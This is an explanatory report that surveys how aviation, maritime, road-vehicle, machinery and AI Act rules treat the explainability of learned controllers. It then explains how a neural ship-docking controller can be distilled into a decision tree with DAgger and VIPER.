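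Under EXP-18 and EXP-19, users should have procedures for responding to the monitors, and the system should tell them about unsafe operating conditions in time to act. This kind of information helped drivers in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, and providing it doesn't require a surrogate. EASA also points out that an explanation won't always raise trust, for example when it warns of a malfunction.

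### Explanation doesn't lift the limits on critical functions

Aircraft engineers give each item of software or hardware a development assurance level, from A, where an error could contribute to a catastrophe, down to E, where it has no safety effect. Under Issue 2, EASA will initially accept supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, only in items at level C or below. It limits unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, to level D. EASA says this is because it has little operating experience with its own guidance and doesn't yet have a way for applicants to meet some of the harder objectives.

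The limit covers machine learning in general, including decision trees fitted to data. Issue 2 does not exempt models that people can read, so making a model interpretable is not enough to get it certified. EASA might reasonably treat a finished tree as a learned model because its thresholds come from data, though a developer might argue that its fixed tests and formulas make it ordinary software.

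EASA does not assume that every permitted model can be explained. One part of its framework deals with the remaining risk, because "we may not always be able to open the 'AI black box'". In its guidance, EASA therefore treats insight into a model as valuable but incomplete, and combines it with monitoring and limits on use.

### Where a surrogate would fit

Issue 2 uses "surrogate" in a different sense. Aircraft engineers often replace a slow physics simulation with a faster model trained on its results, for instance to compare many wing designs. EASA warns that such a model can be "another step away from reality" and adds two objectives for it. The applicant should establish how accurate the original simulation is (SU-01), and identify and reduce the extra uncertainty that the surrogate introduces (SU-02).

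The text does not extend SU-01 and SU-02 to a tree that explains a neural network, but their reasoning applies well there. For the docking tree, they would require evidence of both how well the network docks and the tree's fidelity. EASA notes that abrupt changes in the original can make a surrogate hard to build. A tree can also cause difficulty by jumping from one formula to another where the network changes smoothly.

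A surrogate seems acceptable as an explanation method under EXP-03, because EASA leaves the choice of method to the applicant and local approximation is itself a small surrogate. Issue 2 doesn't name decision trees for this purpose or set a minimum fidelity.

A surrogate might also need qualification as a tool, a formal assessment that it is fit for its task. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) proposes a rule for AI-based tools that approved organisations use. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If a safety activity relies on the output without such a check, the tool should be qualified to match the risk. Under this rule, an engineer would probably not need to qualify the docking tree if they used it to find suspicious states and then tested the network itself in them, but probably would if they used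 the tree as proof that the network has no unintended behaviour.

### From guidance to rules

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The notice is a draft for consultation and is not binding. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act. The Act leaves civil aviation largely to the sector's own legislation, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

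The notice turns the general approach of Issue 2 into a common framework for all of aviation, covering AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that EASA wants systems to be reliable and "operationally understandable", and would allow controlled experiments in lower-risk areas. Halldale's article on the proposal, *Navigating the Runway*, lists explainability, technical robustness, risk mitigation and human oversight among the framework's elements.

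EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base this rulemaking on Issue 2, so the explainability objectives probably carry over in substance, along with the choice of method. EASA's paper for Asia and the Pacific also suggests this. It describes transparency as the information that users, organisations and authorities need to understand a system's function, limitations, assumptions and outputs, with a level of explanation that fits the context. The questions it suggests for applicants mention explanations once, alongside alerts, override and training, and none is about how a model reaches a particular output.

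The proposal is not yet final. Comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses. EASA also planned a second notice for 2026 to fit the general framework to the rules for particular areas such as airworthiness and flight operations, but it had not appeared by September either. The terms of reference list 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend. In *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a presentation for the agency, Waller gives 2024 to 2027 as the period for this phase of work.

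Developers will also need an industry standard that does for machine learning roughly what DO-178C does for conventional software. A joint working group of two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, has been drafting one under the numbers ED-324 and ARP6983. Issue 2 describes the standard as work in progress that is expected to provide missing means of compliance. Waller still listed the group as a partner in November 2025. EASA's September 2026 overview of its recent AI work doesn't mention the standard, so an applicant shouldn't assume that EASA accepts it or that it settles the use of surrogates. Such standards are voluntary, although a regulator can recognise one as a way to comply.

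EASA's guidance is only now starting to cover reinforcement learning, the method used to train the docking controller. Issue 2 defines the method but leaves guidance on it to a later issue. Proposed Issue 03 (EASA, 2026), released in June 2026 and open for comment until 12 August, adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems. A rulemaking process based on Issue 2 therefore started without objectives for controllers trained this way.

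Issue 2 does cover a surrogate tree trained on the network's recorded states and actions, because that is supervised learning, even though the network itself wasn't trained that way. Replacing the network with the tree would do little to get around the gap, however, because EASA also wants evidence that training data are correct, and here the "correct" answers would be commands from a network that nobody had assured.

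The only detailed public account of Proposed Issue 03 used here is a personal essay, mefby.vercel.app's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), which is a weak source for a regulator's position. The essay describes the draft as non-binding and reports that the draft keeps the division between explanations for users and for developers. It also reports that EASA treats the operational design domain as a "proxy" for traceability. A developer who cannot link an output to a requirement can at least show that the output occurred in conditions the system was designed for. For Level 3, the draft apparently allows an independent system to take over monitoring from a human. A surrogate trained to imitate the network would be a doubtful independent monitor, because it would tend to copy the network's mistakes.

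### Classification societies and DNV

A ship's approval involves more private organisations than an aircraft's. A classification society publishes rules for hulls, machinery and control systems, checks designs against them, and surveys the ship during construction and regularly afterwards. If the ship complies, the society gives it a class, which insurers generally expect. Many governments also authorise societies to inspect and certify ships on their behalf, so a society can apply both its own rules and international law to the same ship.

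A ship must meet DNV's applicable class rules to get or keep its class, but DNV's recommended practices are guidance and become mandatory only if a contract, a class rule or an authority requires them. DNV-RP-0671 (2023) is a recommended practice for AI-enabled systems. It follows the same approach as DNV's proposal for modular claims, in which DNV asks for development documents and for a form of traceability that links claims to evidence instead of requirements to lines of code.

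DNV's March 2026 position paper, *Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, isn't binding either. DNV argues that suitable assurance methods already exist, but that developers have to combine them with the practices they use to deploy, monitor and update machine-learning models. It wants assurance to continue throughout a system's life and to cover the AI component, the surrounding system, the operating setting and governance. The setting matters even if the docking controller's weights never change, because thrusters can wear or a harbour authority can move a pontoon, and evidence gathered before the change may no longer apply.

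DNV's public summary of the position paper lists assurance cases, risk models that account for uncertainty, and continuous monitoring, but does not mention explainability or surrogates. In an approach built on claims and evidence, a developer could use a surrogate, since any evidence that supports a claim is allowed, and DNV researchers had already argued in 2019 that explanations could serve as evidence. But the developer could also argue for safety from test results and monitoring alone, if they were strong enough.

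### The IMO's code for autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), a United Nations agency, sets international rules for ships. In May 2026 its Maritime Safety Committee adopted a code for maritime autonomous surface ships, the MASS Code. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the code took effect on 1 July 2026 for cargo ships covered by SOLAS, the main international convention on safety at sea, but is not mandatory. It does not cover passenger ferries, so it would not apply to *milliAmpere*.

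The code is goal-based, meaning it sets the safety level a ship must reach and leaves designers some freedom in how to reach it. An autonomous or remotely controlled cargo ship should be as safe as a conventional one and must still meet SOLAS and the other mandatory rules. The IMO emphasises risk assessment, robust design, cybersecurity and remote operations centres. The master keeps overall responsibility at all times, even when ashore.

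A master can hardly exercise that responsibility without knowing what the ship is doing and when to intervene, so the code's emphasis on human oversight implies that operators need information. The IMO's account describes no duty on the crew to interpret a system's outputs, no test of whether they can, and no requirement for insight into a model, and it doesn't mention surrogates. A goal-based code shouldn't rule out a surrogate, but the designer would have to show that the surrogate helped the ship meet a safety goal.

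The IMO plans to learn from voluntary use before it makes the code binding. In December 2026 the committee is due to set up a working group to prepare an experience-building phase. Work on the mandatory version and a new SOLAS chapter to make it binding is due in 2028. The IMO expects to adopt that version by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032.

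## What do the rules for road vehicles and robots require?

The EU has had binding rules for driverless road vehicles since 2022, about a decade before the IMO expects to have a mandatory code for ships. The rules work through type approval, in which a national authority examines and approves one design, and the manufacturer may then sell every vehicle built to it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the technical requirements for systems that do all the driving with nobody supervising. The manufacturer has to show that its vehicle creates no more risk than a manually driven one in a comparable service.

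### How the EU approves a driverless vehicle

A manufacturer can apply for approval only for vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area, run on a fixed route between two points, or park themselves. The EU has approved such vehicles under a small-series scheme, which allows at most 1,500 registrations of each type a year. The European Commission planned to have rules for unlimited numbers by July 2024. In March 2026, its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made unlimited numbers possible only for automated parking, where vehicles move very slowly, and added separate technical requirements for it.

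The manufacturer defines the operational design domain within the permitted use. The system must recognise conditions such as rain, fog, darkness and the state of the lane markings. When it reaches the limit of its domain, it must stop the vehicle in the safest place it can. A narrow domain makes approval easier because the tests only have to cover conditions in which the vehicle will drive.

Those tests use traffic scenarios, grouped into normal driving, critical situations and failures. Some have numerical limits. For example, if a slower car cuts in front, the system must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision, at the speeds of that moment, is above

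*T* = *v* / 2β + ρ + τ / 2

Here *v* is the difference in speed, β is the strongest braking assumed (6 metres per second squared), ρ is the delay before braking starts (0.1 seconds) and τ is the time the brakes take to reach full force (0.3 seconds). The first term, *v*/2β, is the time it would take, at the original closing speed, to cover the distance *v*²/2β by which the gap shrinks during constant braking at β. The other two terms allow for the delay and the gradual build-up of braking. At a difference of 60 kilometres per hour, the limit is 1.39 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.64 seconds. For a bus with standing passengers, the Commission assumes much gentler braking, which raises the limit to 3.63 seconds. The duty applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in.

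An inspector can check that limit on a test track without knowing anything about the software. The inspector can also check the requirement that a vehicle travelling at up to 60 kilometres per hour avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 kilometres per hour. The Commission's example scenarios include people crossing outside a crosswalk, which Uber's software did not allow for in Tempe. Uber's car was going too fast for the pedestrian requirement to apply, but a manufacturer must also devise its own scenarios for any other critical situation it could reasonably foresee.

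The authority chooses the combinations of speed, target and road curvature to test. It has to conduct or witness physical tests, which simulation cannot replace. It also simulates faults in individual units to see how the system reacts. The manufacturer has to satisfy the authority that the vehicle would still be under safe control in conditions that nobody tested.

The manufacturer also sets its own overall risk target. The Commission suggests an indicative rate of one death per 10 million hours of operation, and accepts other measures if the manufacturer can justify them. By the formula for failure-free testing, confirming that rate with 95 percent confidence would take about 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles running day and night would need more than two years to drive that long, so the authority has to decide on other evidence.

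Part of that evidence comes from an authority's audit of the manufacturer's safety management system, meaning its processes for design, testing, tracking failures, releasing software and dealing with problems after sale. If the manufacturer passes, it receives a certificate that lasts up to three years. The authority can withdraw the certificate if the manufacturer leaves major faults in its processes uncorrected. Without a valid certificate, the manufacturer cannot get the vehicle approved.

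After sale, the manufacturer must report safety-critical events without delay and some other problems within a month. Every year it must also show that the vehicles still perform as they did in the assessment. The vehicle must log events such as collisions, failures and the start of an emergency manoeuvre. Each entry gives the time, the place, the software version and, "as appropriate", the reason. The list of events doesn't include the labels the software gives to objects, which investigators relied on in Tempe. A log that met the minimum could therefore record when emergency braking began but not what the software had classified a pedestrian as.

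### What the manufacturer has to explain

The manufacturer also submits a documentation package, parts of which almost require insight into the model. The package must list every input and sensed variable and describe how each one affects the system's behaviour. It must show how the developers determined that the system's logic was properly implemented. Its hazard analysis must cover the system's driving decisions, including those in emergency manoeuvres.

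If these rules applied to the docking controller, its developer would have to describe the effects of nine inputs. The developer could, for example, run the controller, observe that the vessel slows down as the closest obstacle gets nearer, and report that. This description would be crude, because the effect of each input depends on the other eight. A surrogate tree could describe the effect separately for different groups of states. The Commission doesn't prescribe a method or a level of accuracy, so both descriptions might pass. For a car steered from camera images, "variable" presumably refers to the camera signal or the detected objects, since a separate description of every pixel would not be useful.

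When the authority assesses the safety concept, it makes spot checks to establish that the supporting argument is "understandable and logical" and that the manufacturer has put it into practice. A manufacturer can make such an argument even if nobody can interpret the network, for instance by fitting a separate braking system that works whatever the network commands. The Commission lists this kind of redundancy among the possible safety measures. Commercially sensitive analysis can stay on the manufacturer's premises if the authority can inspect it there. This analysis could include a surrogate model.

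Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, studies this regulation as a response to systems that regulators cannot fully inspect. He finds that scenario tests evaluate the behaviour of the whole system rather than the mechanisms of specific components, and the regulation's text supports this. The fault simulations and the documents do cover individual parts, but only down to what the Commission calls units, the smallest components that an assessor treats as single entities. A neural network on a car's computer would normally be inside one of these units, so the assessor could check the unit's inputs and outputs without examining the network's layers.

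The sociologist Jenna Burrell described three kinds of opacity, which come from corporate secrecy, a lack of technical training and the complexity of learned models. Eriksson adds another, which comes from behaviour that emerges when a vehicle interacts with an open physical environment. This weakens the case for requiring interpretable controllers, because a developer could know every rule in a car's controller and still need road trials to find out how cyclists would react to the car.

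His main criticism is that approval never resolves the uncertainty. Operational design domains limit the uncertainty, but testing on public roads and surveillance after sale carry it into everyday use, making the public subjects in a continuing experiment. This seems fair, given how long it would take to confirm the Commission's suggested death rate. The cap of 1,500 registrations has kept the experiment small. Lifting the cap elsewhere would expose more people to whatever the tests missed, though it would also produce evidence faster.

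### The UN regulation

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. It adopted the same requirements under two agreements because countries belong to different treaties. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle approved in one participating country can be sold in the others without further checks, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The United States, Canada and China are outside that agreement and were among 13 countries that voted for the requirements under a 1998 agreement, which does not require countries to accept each other's approvals. The version for the 1958 agreement is UN Regulation No. 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, and it covers trucks and buses as well as cars.

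Sources disagree on when it takes effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave roughly one month, while the secretary of the UN working party told the news agency AFP that he expected January 2027. January is more plausible for Regulation No. 185, because governments in the 1958 agreement normally have six months to object to a new regulation.

The UN rules put more weight on the safety case than the EU regulation does. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes an approach built around the safety case, with no fixed test procedures. (A GTR is a Global Technical Regulation, the form the rules take under the 1998 agreement.) The manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It also needs an audited safety management system, credible test tools, a data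 recorder and continuous monitoring after sale. The proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) calls for virtual, track and real-world testing.

These main requirements do not include an explanation of a learned model. Siddartha Khastgir, who heads research on safe autonomy at Warwick Manufacturing Group, calls the approach "technology neutral" in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). A surrogate is therefore optional evidence, as it is under DNV's approach. According to the draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers should explain how they define and apply the benchmark of a competent and careful driver. The guidance does not presume that any single approach is better than the rest.

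### Britain and the United States

Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in 2024, but many of its provisions were not in force when Mondaq reviewed it in early 2026. A vehicle will need to pass a "self-driving test", which requires it to be able to travel safely and legally with nobody monitoring it. The government will judge this against a statement of safety principles. It published a draft of the statement on 17 June 2026 and took comments until 9 September.

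The draft's ten principles, listed in the National Law Review, describe how a vehicle should drive. It should obey traffic law, keep control, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather, and interact safely with emergency services and vulnerable road users. It should also "behave in a predictable manner", which the draft explains as a way that other road users understand. For example, a cyclist should be able to tell that a car is giving way, but neither the cyclist nor the government needs to know which part of a network made it do so.

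The Act is stricter about what companies tell the government. Each vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or the software developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives. Giving false or misleading information about a vehicle's safety will be an offence, and the person the company nominates to answer for its information can also be liable, although due diligence is a defence. A company that submitted a surrogate as a description of its controller would therefore have good reason to check the surrogate's fidelity first.

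US law has no type approval. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting the federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects and order recalls. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) requested comments on a project that evaluated how 81 of these standards apply to new designs, particularly vehicles that drive themselves. The standards deal mostly with equipment and crash protection, such as brakes, lights and seat belts, and none requires a manufacturer to explain how driving software reaches a decision. Since 2021 NHTSA has also required companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving.

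The UN vote doesn't change this by itself. A country that votes for a rule under the 1998 agreement has to start its own process for adopting it, but may still decide not to. Before the vote, NHTSA (2026) sought comments on the draft to inform the US position and possible domestic action. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, stresses that the draft relies on a safety case and sets no single performance threshold. If the US adopted the draft, a manufacturer would have to write down why its vehicle is safe, which federal rules don't currently require.

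### Two voluntary standards

Companies can use UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published by the US organisation UL in 2020, to write a safety case. The standard is largely a long list of topics that the safety case must address, including hazards, training data, maintenance and the behaviour of people near the machine. An independent assessor must review the safety case and be able to follow the argument from each claim to its evidence. The standard does not prescribe a particular design, set a pass mark for driving performance or require a neural network to be interpretable. Developers can include an explanation of the network as evidence, but they should expect questions about how reliable that explanation is.

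ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. It is a "publicly available specification", a document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Developers use it to derive safety requirements for an AI component, manage its data, and build an argument that it meets those requirements. The specification treats explainability as one of several properties, including robustness, that may matter for safety. Developers would need an explainability requirement if their safety argument relies on people understanding an output, but might not if it relies on testing and an independent emergency brake. The specification sets no minimum fidelity for surrogate models.

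### Robots and other machinery

The EU regulates industrial robots, warehouse vehicles and most other machines under a separate law, the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230. It replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027 (corrected from 14 January in the original text). It largely excludes aircraft, ships and type-approved road vehicles, so it would not cover the docking controller.

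The strictest procedure applies when a learned component performs a safety function and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. A safety function is one that protects people and whose failure would raise the risk to them, such as stopping a robot arm when somebody steps into its working area. The manufacturer cannot approve such a component alone. A notified body, an independent organisation designated by an EU government, must take part in the assessment.

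It is unclear whether this wording covers a network whose weights are fixed before sale, since such a network learned its behaviour from data but no longer evolves. A cautious manufacturer would ask a notified body early. Many manufacturers can avoid the question by letting the network choose the arm's movements while a conventional device, such as a light curtain wired to a safety relay, stops the arm. The network then performs no safety function, so nobody has to interpret it to show that the arm will stop.

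For control systems with self-evolving behaviour or logic that are designed to operate with some autonomy, the Regulation adds further requirements:

- The system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- Where software performs a safety function, the machine must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions. The data must be kept for one year, solely so that the manufacturer can show an authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine complies.
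- It must be possible to correct the machine at all times, to keep it safe.

The phrase "decision-making process" in the recording duty could mean more than a list of commands. For a network that stops a robot arm, an engineer could reproduce each decision from a log of sensor inputs, outputs and software versions. The Regulation does not list the data to record, so it is unclear whether an authority would also want the reasons for each decision.

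The ergonomics requirements do include reasons. Where relevant, a machine of this kind should communicate its planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way, "such as what it is going to do and why". This is the most direct requirement for an explanation in the road vehicle and machinery laws described here. A warehouse robot could often meet it with a message such as "stopping, person ahead", taken from its conventional software. If a single network turned camera images directly into wheel commands, no such message would exist, and the manufacturer would need a surrogate or another method to produce one. The Regulation has no test of whether the stated reason is the robot's actual reason.

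### The AI Act and its limited reach

The EU AI Act sets general transparency rules for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires the provider, usually the developer, to make a system transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks, maintenance and human oversight. "Where applicable", the instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output.

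How much insight this requires depends on what "interpret" means. An officer using the docking controller could be said to interpret a thruster command if they know what it will do to the vessel and when not to rely on it, even if they don't know why the network produced it. The words "where applicable" suggest that legislators did not expect every system to provide explanations. But a provider whose deployers could not make sense of an output could hardly claim to have met the article's main requirement.

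Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system in use must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its capacities and limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available, and to disregard or override that output or stop the system. A surrogate could be one of those interpretation tools. A stop button, good training and a warning when the system leaves its domain would directly meet several of the other requirements.

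Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act mostly do not apply directly to cars, aircraft and marine equipment. These products already have their own approval authorities and detailed technical rules, many of which follow international agreements, and a second approval under the Act would have overlapped with the existing one. The Act therefore lists their laws separately, and the Commission must take the high-risk requirements, including both articles, into account when it writes future AI rules under those laws. EASA's draft rules for aviation show how the requirements can reach a sector this way. A ship's controller that is not regulated marine equipment may fall outside the high-risk rules altogether.

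The AI Act's high-risk rules used to apply directly to machinery, so robot manufacturers had to comply with both the Act and the Machinery Regulation. Under the deal that the European Parliament and the Council reached in May 2026, those rules no longer apply directly to machinery either, and the Commission can add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation instead. Future requirements for robots may therefore be based on Articles 13 and 14 of the Act, but manufacturers would have to meet them under machinery law.

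The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### The regimes side by side

| Regime | Binding? | Transparency asked for | Insight into the model required? |
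|---|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Yes | Development documents, recorded data, operator information | In part: the effect of each input and the decision-making process, with no set method or accuracy |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Yes, in countries that apply it, probably from January 2027 | Development documents, claims linked to evidence, recorded data | Not among the main requirements |
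| UN Global Technical Regulation | Only once a country adopts it in its own law | As for Regulation No. 185 | Not among the main requirements |
| Britain's 2024 Act and draft safety principles | The Act is, though many provisions were not in force in early 2026; the principles are a draft | Accurate safety information for the government | No |
| US federal rules | Yes | Crash reports and self-certification of equipment | No |
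| UL 4600 | No | Development documents, claims linked to evidence | No |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | No | Development documents, requirements linked to evidence | Only if the developer's safety argument depends on it |
| EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 | Yes, from 20 January 2027 | Development documents, recorded data, operator information | Only where the reason for a planned action depends on the model |
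| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028, but not directly for cars, aircraft, marine equipment or machinery | Operator information | Enough to interpret the output, with no set method |

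## How is a neural controller turned into a decision tree?

The rules let developers choose the surrogate, and researchers often choose a decision tree fitted to the network's recorded commands. Fitting the tree only once can fail badly, because a controller's commands affect which states the robot reaches next.

### Fitting a tree to recorded commands

Suppose the record contains four moments from a docking run. At 5, 10, 50 and 60 metres from the berth, the network set a thruster to −40, −30, 70 and 80 kilonewtons. A fitting program tries every threshold on every input and predicts the average command on each side. A split at 30 metres gives predictions of −35 and 75, for a total squared error of 100. Either of the other two splits on distance gives an error of 7,400.

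The program keeps the best test and repeats the search within each group until the groups are small or the errors are low. Each final group becomes a leaf that outputs the group's average command, or the most common one if the network chooses from a fixed list such as left, right and stay. CART, the standard algorithm of this kind, never revises an earlier test, so its tree may not be the most accurate one of its size.

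### Small errors lead to unfamiliar states

A tree can match nearly every record and still control the vessel badly. Suppose the docking network always starts to slow down 50 metres from the quay, so its records contain no fast approaches at 20 metres. If the tree slows the vessel slightly late, the vessel reaches 20 metres too fast, and the tree's command there comes from a leaf fitted to slow approaches. The next state may be even further from anything in the records.

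Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage, which Ross and Bagnell had proved in an earlier paper. A run lasts *T* steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. The error rate ε is the share of states in the network's own runs where the tree's command differs from the network's. The tree's total cost can then exceed the network's by up to

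*T*²ε

For a typical docking of 800 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is 640 out of a possible 800. A tree can reach this figure if it gives the wrong command at the first step in 80 percent of runs and matches the network in every other state the network visits. Its error rate is 0.8 / 800 = 0.001. If the vessel never recovers from that first mistake, and the network would have docked at no cost, the average extra cost is 0.8 × 800 = 640.

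### DAgger

DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), the method that Ross and colleagues proposed, adds the missing states to the data:

1. Run the network and record its states and commands.
2. Fit a tree to the records.
3. Let the tree steer, and record the states it reaches.
4. Compute what the network would have done in each of those states.
5. Add these new pairs to all the earlier ones and fit a new tree.
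6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, then keep the tree that performs best in validation.

In the docking example, step 3 would produce the fast approach at 20 metres, and step 4 would supply the network's command for it. Early trees may steer badly, so the developer can let the network make some of the decisions in the first rounds. Step 4 can be slow when a person is the expert, but a network can label thousands of states in seconds. Step 3 needs a simulator because it would be unsafe to let a half-trained tree dock a real ship.

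The new bound depends on *u*, the most that a single wrong command can add to the total cost if the network takes over straight afterwards. To derive it, let the tree steer for the first few steps and the network for the rest. Moving the handover one step later adds at most *u*, and only if the two disagree at that step. Moving it *T* times, until the tree steers the whole run, adds at most

*uT*ε

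| Method | Largest cost of one mistake | Bound on extra cost (*T* = 800, ε = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | any | 640 |
| DAgger | 5 | 4 |
| DAgger | 800 | 640 |

The loss from a mistake is small if the network can recover within a few steps, for instance by correcting a slightly wrong heading in open water. It can be as large as *T* if one command makes a collision unavoidable, and DAgger's bound is then no better than the bound for plain imitation.

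The table also makes DAgger look better than it should, because it uses the same error rate throughout. For plain imitation, ε is the error rate on states the network visits, but for DAgger it is the error rate on states the successive trees reached, which are more varied, so a small tree will usually make more mistakes in them. DAgger's guarantee also requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to *uT*, which would be in the thousands for the middle row if the constants are near 1. Two of the studies described below used 80 and 10 rounds.

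Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that plain imitation can do much better than *T*²ε suggests. They fit the imitator with logarithmic loss, which penalises it for giving a low probability to the recorded action. If the original policy is deterministic and follows the same rule at every step, the gap between its performance and the imitator's grows only in proportion to *T*. Without further assumptions, DAgger and similar methods cannot improve on that. Roughly, if an imitator chosen from a limited set of candidates reproduces 1,000 recorded runs perfectly, it will probably go wrong in only a few of the next 1,000, and each of those runs falls short of the original by at most *T*. In experiments with networks imitating a simulated walking robot and an Atari player, the performance gap, adjusted for run length, did not widen as runs got longer.

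This result is of little help with small trees because it assumes that one of the candidates matches the original policy exactly. A tree small enough for a person to read is unlikely to match a network with 166,405 parameters, so the states that the tree reaches by mistake still matter.

### VIPER

DAgger in its basic form treats all wrong commands alike, so a tree with few leaves may use them on states where mistakes hardly matter. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, changed this with an algorithm called VIPER. It uses two quantities from reinforcement learning:

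- *V*(*s*) is the return from state *s* onwards if the network steers.
- *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the return if the machine takes action *a* first and the network steers from then on.

*V*(*s*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*), where the minimum is over all actions, is the loss from the worst possible action in state *s*. VIPER runs the DAgger loop but resamples the records in proportion to this loss before fitting each tree. Critical states then make up more of the training data, so CART is more likely to separate them from the others.

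An invented example with two states and two commands shows the effect:

| | Open water | Close to the quay |
|---|---|---|
| Number of records | 95 | 5 |
| Network's command | Ahead | Astern |
| *V*: return with that command | 100 | 100 |
| min *Q*: return after the other command | 99 | 40 |
| Weight | 1 | 60 |
| Share of the data before resampling | 95% | 5% |
| Share of the data after resampling | 24% | 76% |

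Suppose the tree has only one leaf, so it must give the same command in every state. Trained on the original data, it commands "ahead", which is wrong in 5 of the 100 states and loses 5 × 60 = 300. Trained on the resampled data, it commands "astern", which is wrong in 95 states but loses only 95 × 1 = 95. A real tree has more leaves, so its choices would be less crude, but it would still have fewer leaves than situations to cover.

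The losses in the example add up this way only if the two states occur in the same proportions when the tree is in control as they do in the records. A vessel that always goes astern would soon reach other states, so VIPER runs each new tree and collects the states it reaches.

Bastani and colleagues prove that, in a chain of states they constructed, one policy differs from the original in a single state and earns nothing, while another differs almost everywhere and earns nearly the full return.

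The bound on VIPER's performance loss has no separate factor *u*, because the error rate already weights each mistake by how much performance it could lose. The bound strictly applies to a version of the method for models whose training problem is convex, meaning that it has no misleading local optima. Decision trees don't meet this condition, so both VIPER and DAgger are heuristics for trees, and the evidence that they work comes from experiments.

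### How large VIPER's trees are

The main experiment used the Atari game Pong, in which the final score runs from −21 to 21. The network played from screen images, while the tree received seven numbers extracted from the images. VIPER ran for 80 rounds, with 10 games in each. Bastani and colleagues then looked for the smallest tree that reached a given score, counting both tests and leaves as nodes:

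| Score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

The 769-node tree has 385 leaves and matched the network's perfect score of 21 over 50 games. Raising the score from 20 to 21 took six times as many nodes, so a developer who wanted a readable tree might accept 20. In a safety-critical machine, however, the last few failures may be the ones that matter.

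For cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a cart has to keep a pole upright, VIPER produced a tree with only three nodes (one test and two leaves) that earned the maximum reward of 200. This result is stronger evidence that the task is easy than that VIPER works well, although a rival method that trained a tree without a finished controller to imitate reached only 104 after 200,000 runs. Bastani and colleagues wanted small trees mainly because a computer can prove properties of them more easily.

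VIPER needs values of *Q*, but many training methods don't produce them, including PPO, which trained the docking network. For networks trained with these methods, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability that the network gives each action. This measures how much more likely the network is to choose one action than another, which may be a poor guide to how much damage the less likely action would do.

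Li, Yu and colleagues (2021) object in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* that VIPER still only distinguishes right actions from wrong ones. Suppose one wrong command near the quay would lose 1 point and another would lose 60. VIPER gives the state a weight of 60, but CART then counts both commands as equally wrong. Their method, Dpic, uses the separate loss for each command when building the tree. Used alone, this criterion works only for large trees, so they add a penalty for every departure from the network's choice. They report higher returns than plain imitation on several standard tasks, a commercial fighting game and a driving simulator.

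### Commands on a continuous scale

A thruster can produce any force between its limits, so a tree will almost never match the network exactly. The fitting program therefore minimises the squared error between their outputs, as in the four-record example. VIPER's weighting is also hard to use here, because it needs the lowest *Q* over all actions and the program cannot try every one.

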